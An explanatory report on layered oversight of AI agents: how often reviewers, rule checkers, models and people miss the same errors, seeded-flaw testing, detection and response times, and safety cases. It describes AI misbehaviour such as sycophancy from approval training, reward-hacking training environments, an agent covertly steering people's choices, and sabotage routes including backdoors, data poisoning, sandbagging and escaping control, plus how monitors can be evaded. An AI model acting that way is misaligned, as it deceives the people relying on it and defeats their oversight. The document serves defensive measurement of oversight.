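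Most corrections come with no such figure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* appears to describe a lapse that Anthropic has also disclosed itself. Webull reports that the company fixed the lapse and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. A list of the other places Anthropic checked would be more informative than the statement that it fixed this lapse.

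Anthropic already has the basis for a better record on its training environments. In the spring of 2026, it stopped all changes to them for about a month, flagged more than 10% for problems such as rewarding cheating, and reinstated the flagged ones only after repair. Every repaired environment now needs a new certificate before it can enter another training run. Anthropic could publish the share of certified environments later found to have the same fault. A share close to zero would mean the repairs are working, while one near 10% would mean certification does little to keep faulty environments out of training.

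## Do the layers miss the same errors?

A wrong edit does lasting harm only if the testers, the employee who approves edits and the staff who handle complaints all fail to deal with it. The layers' separate catch rates do not show how often that happens. The joint miss rate of two layers is the first layer's miss rate times the second's conditional miss rate, which is the share of errors missed by the first layer that the second also misses.

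### Shared difficulty and common causes

Two reviewers can miss the same errors without ever influencing each other, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose that 80% of the contracts agent's wrong edits are easy to spot and 20% are hard, and that two equally good reviewers work separately:

| Type of wrong edit | Share of wrong edits | Each reviewer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
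| Easy | 80% | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 16% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 3.25% |

Each reviewer misses 10% overall, so if their errors were independent, both would miss 1%. The actual joint miss rate is 3.25%, because the second reviewer misses 32.5% of the edits that get past the first, most of which are hard ones.

Ghanem uses a formula for this from a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee:

joint miss rate = (A's miss rate × B's miss rate) + covariance

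The covariance measures how far A and B tend to miss the same kinds of error. Here it is 2.25%, and adding it to the predicted 1% gives 3.25%. The covariance can also be negative. Suppose half the wrong edits have a wrong price and half have faulty legal wording. An accountant misses 2% of the first kind and 18% of the second, and a lawyer does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but both miss only 0.36% of the errors.

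Reviewers can also miss the same errors because of a common-cause failure, such as a misleading summary that both rely on. If the summary misleads them on 5% of wrong edits, both will miss at least that 5%, however easy the errors would otherwise be to spot. Showing both reviewers the actual text would fix this. It would help less with edits that are hard to judge even with the full text, for which the company needs a reviewer with different knowledge or a different method.

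### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago with N-version programming, a method for making software more reliable. Several people write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a two-program variant to control its slats and flaps. The method's reliability depends on how often the versions fail on the same inputs.

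*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After every program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

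Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. The programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest. Knight and Leveson later found that programs could fail on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated, which suggests that the inputs themselves were difficult.

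Voting still helped a great deal:

| | Average failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program | 700 |
| Majority of three programs | 40 |
| Majority of three, if failures were independent | about 1 |

The last row is a calculation from the published failure counts of the 27 programs. A company that assumed independence would have correctly expected an improvement, but would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of about 40.

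Supporters of N-version programming objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the shared faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a NASA-led group had reached the same conclusion with programs developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured. They also stressed that they had rejected only the assumption that versions fail independently and had not concluded that N-version programming was useless.

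*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents, which used models from several companies, produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases in a million, compared with a predicted 115. Many programs failed on exactly the same inputs even though different agents had written them in different languages. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

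Majority voting among three of these programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. However, more than half of the original average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and two better programs could easily outvote it. Voting cannot correct a fault that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed on 419 cases.

### Rules and models as checkers

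A company that already uses one model to check its agent could add a second model or a list of fixed rules. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared these options on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a checker should block. The rule layer had 174 rules, each matching a pattern in the action's text. Four language models judged the same actions.

| Pair of checkers | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Actual joint miss rate |
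|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The difference comes from how often the second layer missed an action that the first had also missed. In the first pair, the model missed 59 actions, and the rules missed seven of those, or 12%, which is close to the rules' usual miss rate. In the second pair, each model missed 59 actions, and 29 of those were the same, so the second model missed about half of what the first one missed.

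Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers. If *n* independent layers each miss a share *g* of errors, together they miss *g*ⁿ. Setting this equal to the actual joint miss rate and taking logarithms gives:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(*g*)

For two layers, *g* is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The two models are equivalent to 1.32 independent layers, so the second adds about a third of what an independent checker of the same quality would. The rules and the model are equivalent to 2.06 independent layers, but this estimate is uncertain because there were only seven joint misses. Its 95% interval is about 1.7 to 2.5.

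Using a different company's model helped little. Yang paired a DeepSeek model with each of the other four, and every pair was worth less than 1.5 layers. Some of the overlap comes from actions that are hard for all the models, but estimates of that share ranged from 32% to 62% depending on the method.

The result for rules is less certain. Yang detected no link between the rules' misses and the models' misses, but a planned test failed to establish that they were independent. On a separate set of risky shell commands, where every checker missed most cases, the overlap between the rules' misses and the models' misses was about midway between the level expected under independence and complete overlap. The study also did not include an attacker who adapted to the checkers, and someone who knows the rules can word an action so that none of them matches.

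An independent layer also adds little if it catches too few errors. On actions involving cloud services and similar infrastructure, the rules missed 53% of those they should have blocked. Yang then tested extra rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's overall miss rate by a fifth. But when combined with the original rules and any three of the models, the extra rules caught no additional errors. A company that tested only the rule layer would have seen an improvement that made no difference to the layers' combined performance.

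Defences against jailbreaks have the same problem. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that estimates based on testing the safeguards one at a time overstated how many attacks the full set would stop.

### When escalation counts as a catch

The models in Yang's study could also send an action to a person for review. One of them, recorded as GPT-5.5, did this with 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. The study had no human reviewer, so Yang scored everything twice, first treating a referral as a catch and then as a miss. Five conclusions changed:

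| Question | If a referral is a catch | If a referral is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many dangerous actions does GPT-5.5 miss? | 1.4%, the best of the four models | 9.8%, an ordinary result |
| Do its misses overlap with those of other models? | Less than other pairs | About as much as other pairs |
| How often do rules plus a model clearly beat two models? | In 6 of 12 comparisons | In 12 of 12 |
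| How many more actions does it catch as a fourth model? | 21 | 13 |
| Does pairing it with another company's model help? | Apparently | About half as much |

Yang describes all five as reversals, though some are changes of degree. All five have the same explanation. A model that refers difficult cases gets credit for work that somebody else still has to do. It also appears to miss different errors from the other models, because its referrals hide some of its uncertainty.

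Both methods of scoring are extreme. The first assumes a reviewer who catches everything, and the second assumes one who catches nothing. If the reviewer catches a share *k* of the referred actions, the number that get through is:

8 + 47 × (1 − *k*)

A reviewer who catches 90% leaves about 13 dangerous actions uncaught, or 2.3% of the total, while one who catches 20% leaves about 46, or 8.1%. Here *k* is the reviewer's catch rate on referred actions, which may be lower than their usual rate if the model refers the hardest cases to judge.

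### What a person added to the classifier

Anthropic's experiment, in which 1,053 testers each saw one planted dangerous command, allows a similar calculation with real people. The auto mode classifier judged the same commands, and Anthropic published enough figures to fill in every combination:

| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
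| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands. Adding the person reduces that to 110, so the joint miss rate falls only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Anthropic did not report the rest of this analysis, which is calculated from these published counts. The testers missed 86.4% of all the commands. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have missed about 100 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They missed 110, so the tendency to miss the same commands accounts for about ten of the joint misses. The person added so little mainly because the testers caught so few commands of any kind.

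The testers and the classifier still tended to miss the same commands. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, a difference too large to be due to chance. Perhaps some commands were hard for both to recognize as harmful. But removing this overlap entirely would catch only ten more commands, while a person who caught 60% of commands, with misses independent of the classifier's, would leave about 46 uncaught.

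The count of equivalent layers can also mislead when one layer misses far more than the other, because the lowest possible count is then close to the ideal of 2. For these figures, Yang's formula counts the person and the classifier as 1.92 layers, but it would have given 1.88 even if the person had caught none of the classifier's misses. Yang therefore reports this minimum beside every result.

### Do people and models make different mistakes?

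A more capable reviewer might add much more, because people and models seem to make more varied mistakes than two models do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. Without AI help, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time by plurality vote, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3%.

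The people's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the models' errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The correlation between Sonnet's errors and those of Google's Gemini was higher, at 0.60. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found a larger gap when people and models had to recognise synthetic images in legal evidence. The four models' results had correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 with one another, but 0.26 to 0.34 with people's.

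In the study by Shi and colleagues, people correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. That share fell to 20.6% when, before answering, they saw three possible answers from Sonnet with reasons for each. Their overall accuracy barely changed, because they also did better on questions that Sonnet got right. A company that measured only overall accuracy would therefore not notice that its reviewers were correcting far fewer of the model's errors. The comparison was observational, so the researchers did not treat it as proof that the help caused the drop in corrected errors. But the result fits Ghanem's argument that reviewers should judge before they see a machine's answer.

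A person's answer can also influence the model's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes an analysis of 58 cases from a medical trial. The model's list included all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the doctor, but in only 3% when it answered first. A model that checks an employee's decisions could therefore lose much of its value if it is given the employee's answer first.

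Having layers that make different errors is useful only if the company knows what to do when they disagree. If either layer can block an action, a single correct objection is enough to stop it, but the company also gets both layers' false alarms. If someone has to choose between two answers, they need to know which to trust. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of all questions, yet combining their judgements improved on the AI's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

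### One signal at several stages

Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same measurement. In the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI relied on user approval as one of the rewards in training, as a measure in the A/B test before launch, and as its reason for launching despite the testers' unease.

This made the A/B test weakest against flattery, the fault that training was most likely to produce. The test could have caught an update that made the model slow or confused, because users would probably have disliked it. But flattery can raise approval, so training on approval is more likely to produce it and an approval test is more likely to pass it. The test's catch rate on faults in general would therefore have been a poor estimate of its catch rate on flattery.

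The testers who sensed a problem used different evidence. They had learned OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave and judged the model against those rules. OpenAI has not separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the update's other changes.

The contracts company would create the same problem if it trained its agent on employees' approvals and then used a high approval rate as evidence that the agent was ready for more customers. Checking a random sample of edits against the customers' terms would be a better test, because the agent could have learned to persuade employees to approve incorrect prices.

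### Failure modes shared by alignment techniques

Dung and Mai look for shared weaknesses among methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. Besides learning from human feedback, they consider six techniques:

- **AI feedback:** a model applies written principles in place of human raters.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposing sides before a human judge.
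- **Representation engineering:** developers find and change the internal activity linked to traits such as dishonesty.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined result.

They then ask which techniques might fail under each of seven conditions:

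| Condition | Techniques that might fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost or loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; unclear for debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| A model learns early to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
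| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad behaviour causes wider misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

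Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five of the seven weaknesses, so combining them may add much less safety than one would expect from three layers. They are also the cheap techniques that fit easily into how companies already train models. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since the only weakness the two clearly share is the last one in the table.

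People's ability to judge an AI system's work matters beyond training, because raters, red teamers and employees who approve actions all have to recognise a bad result. If the work became too difficult for people to judge, all these human layers would weaken together.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and uncertain. The table records their judgement of what could go wrong, and nobody has measured how often each failure occurs. Two techniques that share a weakness may still fail on different occasions, and one serious weakness can matter more than five unlikely ones. Their text is also inconsistent with their table in places. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, which they rule out in the table, and that extreme capability is a failure mode for Scientist AI, which they mark as unclear in the table. They leave out monitoring and safety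 tests, which they consider promising because these work so differently from training. The analysis is more useful for choosing which combinations to test than for estimating how safe any of them is.

### What data would settle the question

To measure overlap, a company needs to run each layer on the same cases and record its result before the other layers' results can influence it. Amoei and colleagues propose this kind of audit for hospitals. A doctor makes a diagnosis, a fixed version of the model receives the same information, and experts establish the right answer. Each case goes into one of four groups: both right, only the doctor wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong. The hospital should repeat the audit with doctors who can see the model's answer, since seeing it may change which errors they make.

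Such audits need many cases. In an illustration by Amoei and colleagues, doctors are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases, the model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases, roughly half the observed rate. Suppose the hospital will adopt the model only if the audit can show that joint errors are at most 1.2 times the rate expected under independence. Doctors and a model whose errors really were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000.

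A company that only wants to know how much a person adds to a classifier needs less data, because it has to test the person only on errors that the classifier missed. Anthropic's 1,053 trials included 116 such errors. The person caught 5% of them, with an uncertainty range of about 2% to 11%. Collecting 300 known misses and mixing them into ordinary work would give a more precise estimate. The company would also have to record false alarms and what the person decided about each case that the classifier referred.

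A larger gap in the evidence is that the experiments with programs, rules, models and testers all compare checks on the same item. None follows an error from testing through approval to a customer's complaint. For the contracts agent, staff could take a random sample of edits after launch, identify the wrong ones, and note which involved failure modes the testers had recorded beforehand. They could then compare the employee's catch rate on those errors with the rate on the rest. If the employee caught 80% of the errors the testers had foreseen but only 30% of the others, approval would be a poor backup for testing. If the rates were similar, the company could multiply the two layers' miss rates with more confidence, provided it counted the testers' misses by the number of wrong edits they caused.

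Even good paired data cannot establish independence for the rarest failures. To show that two layers jointly miss fewer than one error in a million, a company would need about three million real errors without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and found the arguments for assuming independence too weak. Without such data, a company can safely assume only that the joint miss rate is no higher than the better layer's own miss rate.

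## How can the whole arrangement be tested?

A company can test how well its layers work together without first proving that they are independent. It can plant errors in ordinary work and count how many get past every layer, or check finished work for real errors. Either way, it needs to state how many errors it will accept, because otherwise it can't tell whether a result such as five wrong prices is a failure.

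### What records and single scores leave out

People and software may not be following a written procedure. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first released models with this safeguard in May 2025. The Next Web reports that until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. One planted request on a feedback platform could have revealed the gap, but testing the classifiers' accuracy could not have.

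A high approval rate is no better as evidence, since an inattentive reviewer will also approve most outputs. Even a measured catch rate can mislead if it covers only one layer. *Beyond accuracy* argues that oversight depends both on appointing competent reviewers and on which outputs reach them.

### From a bound to a testable statement

"The agent should rarely get prices wrong" cannot fail a test, because nobody has said what "rarely" means. A testable version has to specify the harm, the conditions of use, how often the harm may happen and how confident the company needs to be:

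| Part | For the contracts agent |
|---|---|
| Harm | A customer receives a contract with a price more than £1 away from the agreed terms |
| Conditions | This version of the agent, updating existing contracts, with at most 100 edits a day for each reviewer |
| Frequency | Fewer than one edit in 10,000 |
| Confidence | 95%, from a random sample of edits that have passed every layer |

Staff need 30,000 sampled edits without an error to support this statement, by the rule for clean tests. If they allow for one error, they need about 47,000. They should choose the number beforehand, because a team that keeps adding edits until the result looks good will eventually pass some bad agents.

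The US government already uses a bound of this kind for food benefits. Each month, states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). A payment counts as an error if it is wrong by more than a set amount, which was $56 in the 2024 fiscal year. The error rate is the total overpaid or underpaid as a percentage of all benefits. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits.

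Under this definition, overpaying one family by $100 and underpaying another by $100 counts as $200 of error, because the mistakes do not cancel out. But a $50 mistake does not count. The £1 tolerance for the contracts agent has the same weakness of ignoring small errors. An agent that rounded every price down by a few pence would pass, so the company also needs a limit on the total amount lost.

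### Planting errors and counting the misses

A seeded-flaw test measures how many known errors get through. For the contracts agent, it might go like this:

1. Staff write examples of each failure mode they want to test, along with similar edits that are correct.
2. They mix these into ordinary work, rarely enough that reviewers do not start looking for them.
3. A separate program makes sure that no planted error reaches a customer, even if every layer misses it.
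4. Staff record what each layer did with each planted edit. If software referred one to a person, they record what the person decided.
5. They calculate the miss rate for each failure mode, with its uncertainty, and the false alarm rate on the correct edits.

Pistillo and colleagues give two precedents from other industries. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds to see how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories in the US must process test samples alongside those of real patients, without being told the known results, or face sanctions.

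AI developers have started to test their automatic monitors in a similar way. Apollo Research planted failures of varying severity in real records of agents' work to see what Anthropic's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review would miss. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what such monitors flag. The 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's experiment had a different job, approving commands during a coding task.

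The main weakness of these tests is that planted errors may differ from real ones. For example, the company might plant 200 wrong prices and find that its layers miss 20, a miss rate of 10%. Specialists might then check a random sample of everything the agent proposed and find 50 real errors, of which the layers missed 15. The miss rate for real errors would then be 30%, three times the rate measured with planted ones.

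Ghanem proposes tracking the ratio of the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors to its miss rate on independently planted ones. If the ratio is well above 1, the planted errors may be too easy, and staff should write harder ones. Alternatively, the checker may share the agent's blind spots, and the company needs a different checker.

Some errors cannot be detected from the material that reviewers see. In simulating AI checks on food benefits, Chohlas-Wood assumes that software cannot flag income an applicant never disclosed, because the file would contain no sign of it. An auditor who interviews the household again might learn of it. Similarly, a contract file may omit a discount that a salesperson agreed with a customer by phone. Planting errors in the files would not test for this, but calling a random sample of customers could reveal it.

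People and models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues think these tests plausibly overstate how much a company detects in real use. Ghanem recommends keeping the planted examples confidential and replacing them regularly, since an attacker who learned them could design errors that evade the checks.

### End-to-end detection and time to review and patch

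In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues proposed two measures for agents that work inside AI companies. They want the US government to include both measures in a reporting standard, so that officials can see how much review the companies have handed over to AI.

The first is end-to-end detection. A company plants flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across all its agents' activity and reports the share that gets past both monitors and people. Placing them everywhere matters because monitoring has gaps. Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Planting flaws only where the monitors already run would not test those controls.

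The measure should count a flaw as caught only if a person or a blocking system stops or corrects it. A monitor's flag alone should not count, because nobody may read it. Suppose Anthropic planted 100 flaws in a week and its monitors flagged 90. People at the company review about 50 of roughly 100,000 weekly flags. If they picked those 50 at random, they would have about a 4% chance of reading even one of the 90. The company could report that it detected 90% of the flaws if it counted every flag, or almost none if it counted only the flags people read. In practice, the second figure would depend on how well the software that filters the flags puts serious cases at the top.

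The second measure, time to review and patch, adds together three intervals:

- from the agent's action to the monitor's flag
- from the flag to the start of a person's review
- from that review to a fix that stops the harm

In the OpenAI incident that took almost three hours to stop, most of the delay came in the third interval. Reporting the intervals separately shows what to improve. Better monitoring can shorten the first, and more reviewers can shorten the second. A long third interval may mean that reviewers have no authority to stop the agent or do not know how. Ghanem suggests finding this out in advance by running drills and recording how long it takes to halt a system.

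Pistillo and colleagues would also treat a sudden increase in the total as a warning that an incident is overwhelming the reviewers. They want companies to report flags that AI resolves without a person separately, because counting them with the others could hide delays in human review.

Companies should publish both measures together, because the time covers only flagged problems. If a monitor flagged only obvious failures, reviews could be very quick while everything else was missed. An average can also hide long delays. If staff fix nine problems in an hour each and a tenth in 30 days, the median is one hour, even though the agent in the tenth case had a month to do damage.

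Pistillo and colleagues also propose planting flawed proposals among the decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to release a model. They cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. That figure should be compared with how often people would have chosen the same option anyway, but it is a good reason to test senior decision-makers as well as junior reviewers.

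### READY: testing an agent together with its reviewers

Detection tests show how many errors get through, but a company also has to decide how much work to send to people. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) looks for the cheapest combination of an agent and human review that meets a reliability target.

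Their example is a clinical audit. An agent reads a patient's records and answers a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes or no, or that the data are missing or medically ambiguous, and it states how confident it is. The test had 750 cases and 16 agents, and worked as follows:

1. Each agent answered every case.
2. The researchers used half of the cases to set a confidence threshold. The agent's answer would stand if its confidence reached the threshold, and would otherwise go to a clinician.
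3. They chose the threshold that sent the fewest cases to clinicians while beating the reliability target by five percentage points.
4. They then fixed the threshold and applied it to the other 375 cases.
5. The arrangement qualified only if the 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability met the target.

The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

(share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

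Two agents with almost the same accuracy needed very different amounts of review to meet a target of 76%:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, first half of cases | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Answers sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of answers accepted without review | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| 95% lower bound | 79.7% | 82.6% |

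The third row, calculated from the published figures, explains most of the difference. Sonnet 5 was more confident in a correct answer than in a wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 (counting ties as half). Sending Sonnet 5's least confident answers to clinicians therefore removed more of the errors. Clinicians would have to review 960 fewer audits out of every 10,000 with Sonnet 5.

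Part of the gap may come from where the thresholds happened to fall. Agents tend to repeat a few confidence values, such as 90% and 95%, so a small change in the threshold can send many more cases to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen overshot the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents across a range of targets.

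GLM-5.2 seemed to need the least review, at 10.9%, and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target, but it did not qualify because the lower bound was only 72.5%. Even perfect reviewers could not have made it qualify, because too few of its answers would have reached them.

The biggest limitation is that no clinician reviewed any cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the referred cases right. They calculated that, to qualify, the arrangement needed a rate of at least 67.7% with Sonnet 5 and 80.5% with GPT-5.4, so at 75% only Sonnet 5 would qualify. The true rate could well be lower than 90%, since an agent that refers cases sensibly sends people the hardest ones.

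A target of 76% also allows almost one answer in four to be wrong, which would be far too many for contract prices. The basic method counts every wrong answer as equally bad, although a company can add a separate limit on severe harm.

The researchers could test many thresholds on the same saved answers because review came after the agent had finished. The contracts agent is harder to test this way. If an employee rejects an edit halfway through a task, the agent will do something different next, so the company has to test it with reviewers in place.

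### Harm before correction

READY measures whether individual cases turn out right, but the total harm also depends on how long a fault lasts. A simple formula combines the two:

harmful actions before correction = daily actions × failure rate × joint miss rate × days to correction

If the contracts agent makes 10,000 edits a day, one in 1,000 is wrong, the layers together miss 10% of the wrong ones and the company takes 20 days to correct the fault, 20 wrong edits take effect:

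10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 20 = 20

Halving either the joint miss rate to 5% or the delay to 10 days reduces this to 10. On these figures, the company should choose whichever is cheaper, though two complications can change that.

Some errors keep doing damage until someone corrects them, such as a wrong price that a customer pays every day. If one new contract a day is wrong and all of them are corrected after 20 days, each stays wrong for 10 days on average, which makes 200 days of wrong charges. Halving the miss rate reduces this to 100 days. Halving the delay before correction instead reduces it to 50, because there are half as many wrong contracts and each stays wrong for half as long.

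The delay may also depend on the miss rate. If the company stops the agent only when a customer complains, better layers lengthen the wait for a complaint, just as a smaller release does, and about as many wrong edits get through before one arrives. The company can avoid this by counting the errors its layers catch. They were already stopping nine wrong edits a day, enough to reveal the fault almost immediately.

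The formula fails for a single irreversible catastrophe. Suppose one action in a million is an attempt to delete the entire contract archive and all its backups, and the layers miss 10% of these attempts. Over 20 days, the formula gives 0.02 harmful actions, which sounds negligible. But the archive is either intact or gone, and correcting the agent after the deletion will not bring it back. What matters is the chance that it happens at all while the agent is in use:

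1 − (1 − failure rate × joint miss rate)^(number of actions)

| Over a year at 10,000 actions a day | Chance of losing the archive |
|---|---|
| Original arrangement | 31% |
| Half the joint miss rate | 17% |
| Half the time to correct the agent after a deletion | 31% |
| Permission removed after the first attempt, if the layers catch it | 10% |

Speed can still help if the company responds to a near miss. The first attempt has a 90% chance of being caught, and if staff then remove the agent's permission to delete the archive, the agent cannot try again. Removing the permission before launch would be safer still. Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion for deciding how much an AI system may do alone, because it "converts an error into a cost".

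### Safety cases

A company that has run all these tests still has to argue that the results show the risk is acceptable. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. It links evidence to the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and engineers should maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system.

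Part of a safety case for the contracts agent might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot delete signed contracts | Attempts by testers on the live system | A deletion by any route |
| Reviewers catch at least 80% of the wrong edits they see | Planted errors, early and late in the day, checked against real errors | A lower catch rate in either |
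| The company can stop the agent within an hour | Unannounced drills | A drill that takes longer |
| Fewer than one edit in 10,000 gives a customer a wrong price | A random sample of edits that have passed every layer | More errors than the sampling plan allows |

Anthropic has published several arguments of this kind about the risk of its models sabotaging the work they do. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned autonomous actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

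A February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how such an argument covers several safeguards. Anthropic examines what the model can do, including on long software tasks, and whether it could have distorted the evidence by deliberately underperforming. The company then describes its security, monitoring and other safeguards and their limitations. It assesses different routes to harm separately, such as hiding backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of later models, or escaping the company's control and operating alone. This is useful because a safeguard that blocks one route may not block another. Network security might stop a model from copying itself to outside computers, but it would not stop the model from deliberately doing poor safety research.

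Outsiders also need to check the argument, since a developer has an incentive to believe its own product is safe. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 report (METR, 2026). METR reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised one it received on 3 March.

A more critical review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found that DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. DeepMind had also limited the claim to "internal deployment" without saying whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's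 roughly 185,000 employees.

DeepMind argued that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight would stop anything less stealthy. Barrett and colleagues reply with two accidents in which ordinary controls let through a bad change that nobody had tried to hide. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on a release or published it only as research, and they regard its gaps as typical of the field.

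### What a safety case must show about people

Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind relied on human oversight without saying what it consisted of. DeepMind had compared the model to an employee under supervision. But AI systems can work faster and on a larger scale than employees, many copies can make the same mistake, and the systems can produce more than people can realistically review.

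A safety case that relies on reviewers therefore has to include their workload, the time they have for it and the share of real errors they catch under those conditions. It also has to show that they meet the conditions for good review, including the authority to stop the system. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend setting minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions, naming someone responsible for the safety of the whole system, and stating which failure rates will halt the release or trigger a rollback. For AI in public services, *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies the assessment and who can scrutinise it, since a public body may do both.

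The tests also have to reflect the people who will do the job and the hours they will work. If the company measures its catch rate with three experienced contract lawyers at ten in the morning, it still won't know how much a new clerk will catch at five in the afternoon.

### When the results go out of date

A safety case covers a particular system, workload and group of people. Changing any of them can invalidate part of it, though the company may not have to start again. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes that need only a new calculation from those that need new tests. Applied to the contracts agent, and extended to its reviewers, their approach gives:

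| What changes | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| The reliability target or the cost of a review | Recalculate from existing records |
| The definition of an error | Re-score saved results if they contain enough detail; otherwise run the tests again |
| The model, its tools or its permissions | Run the tests again, and measure again how far the layers' misses overlap |
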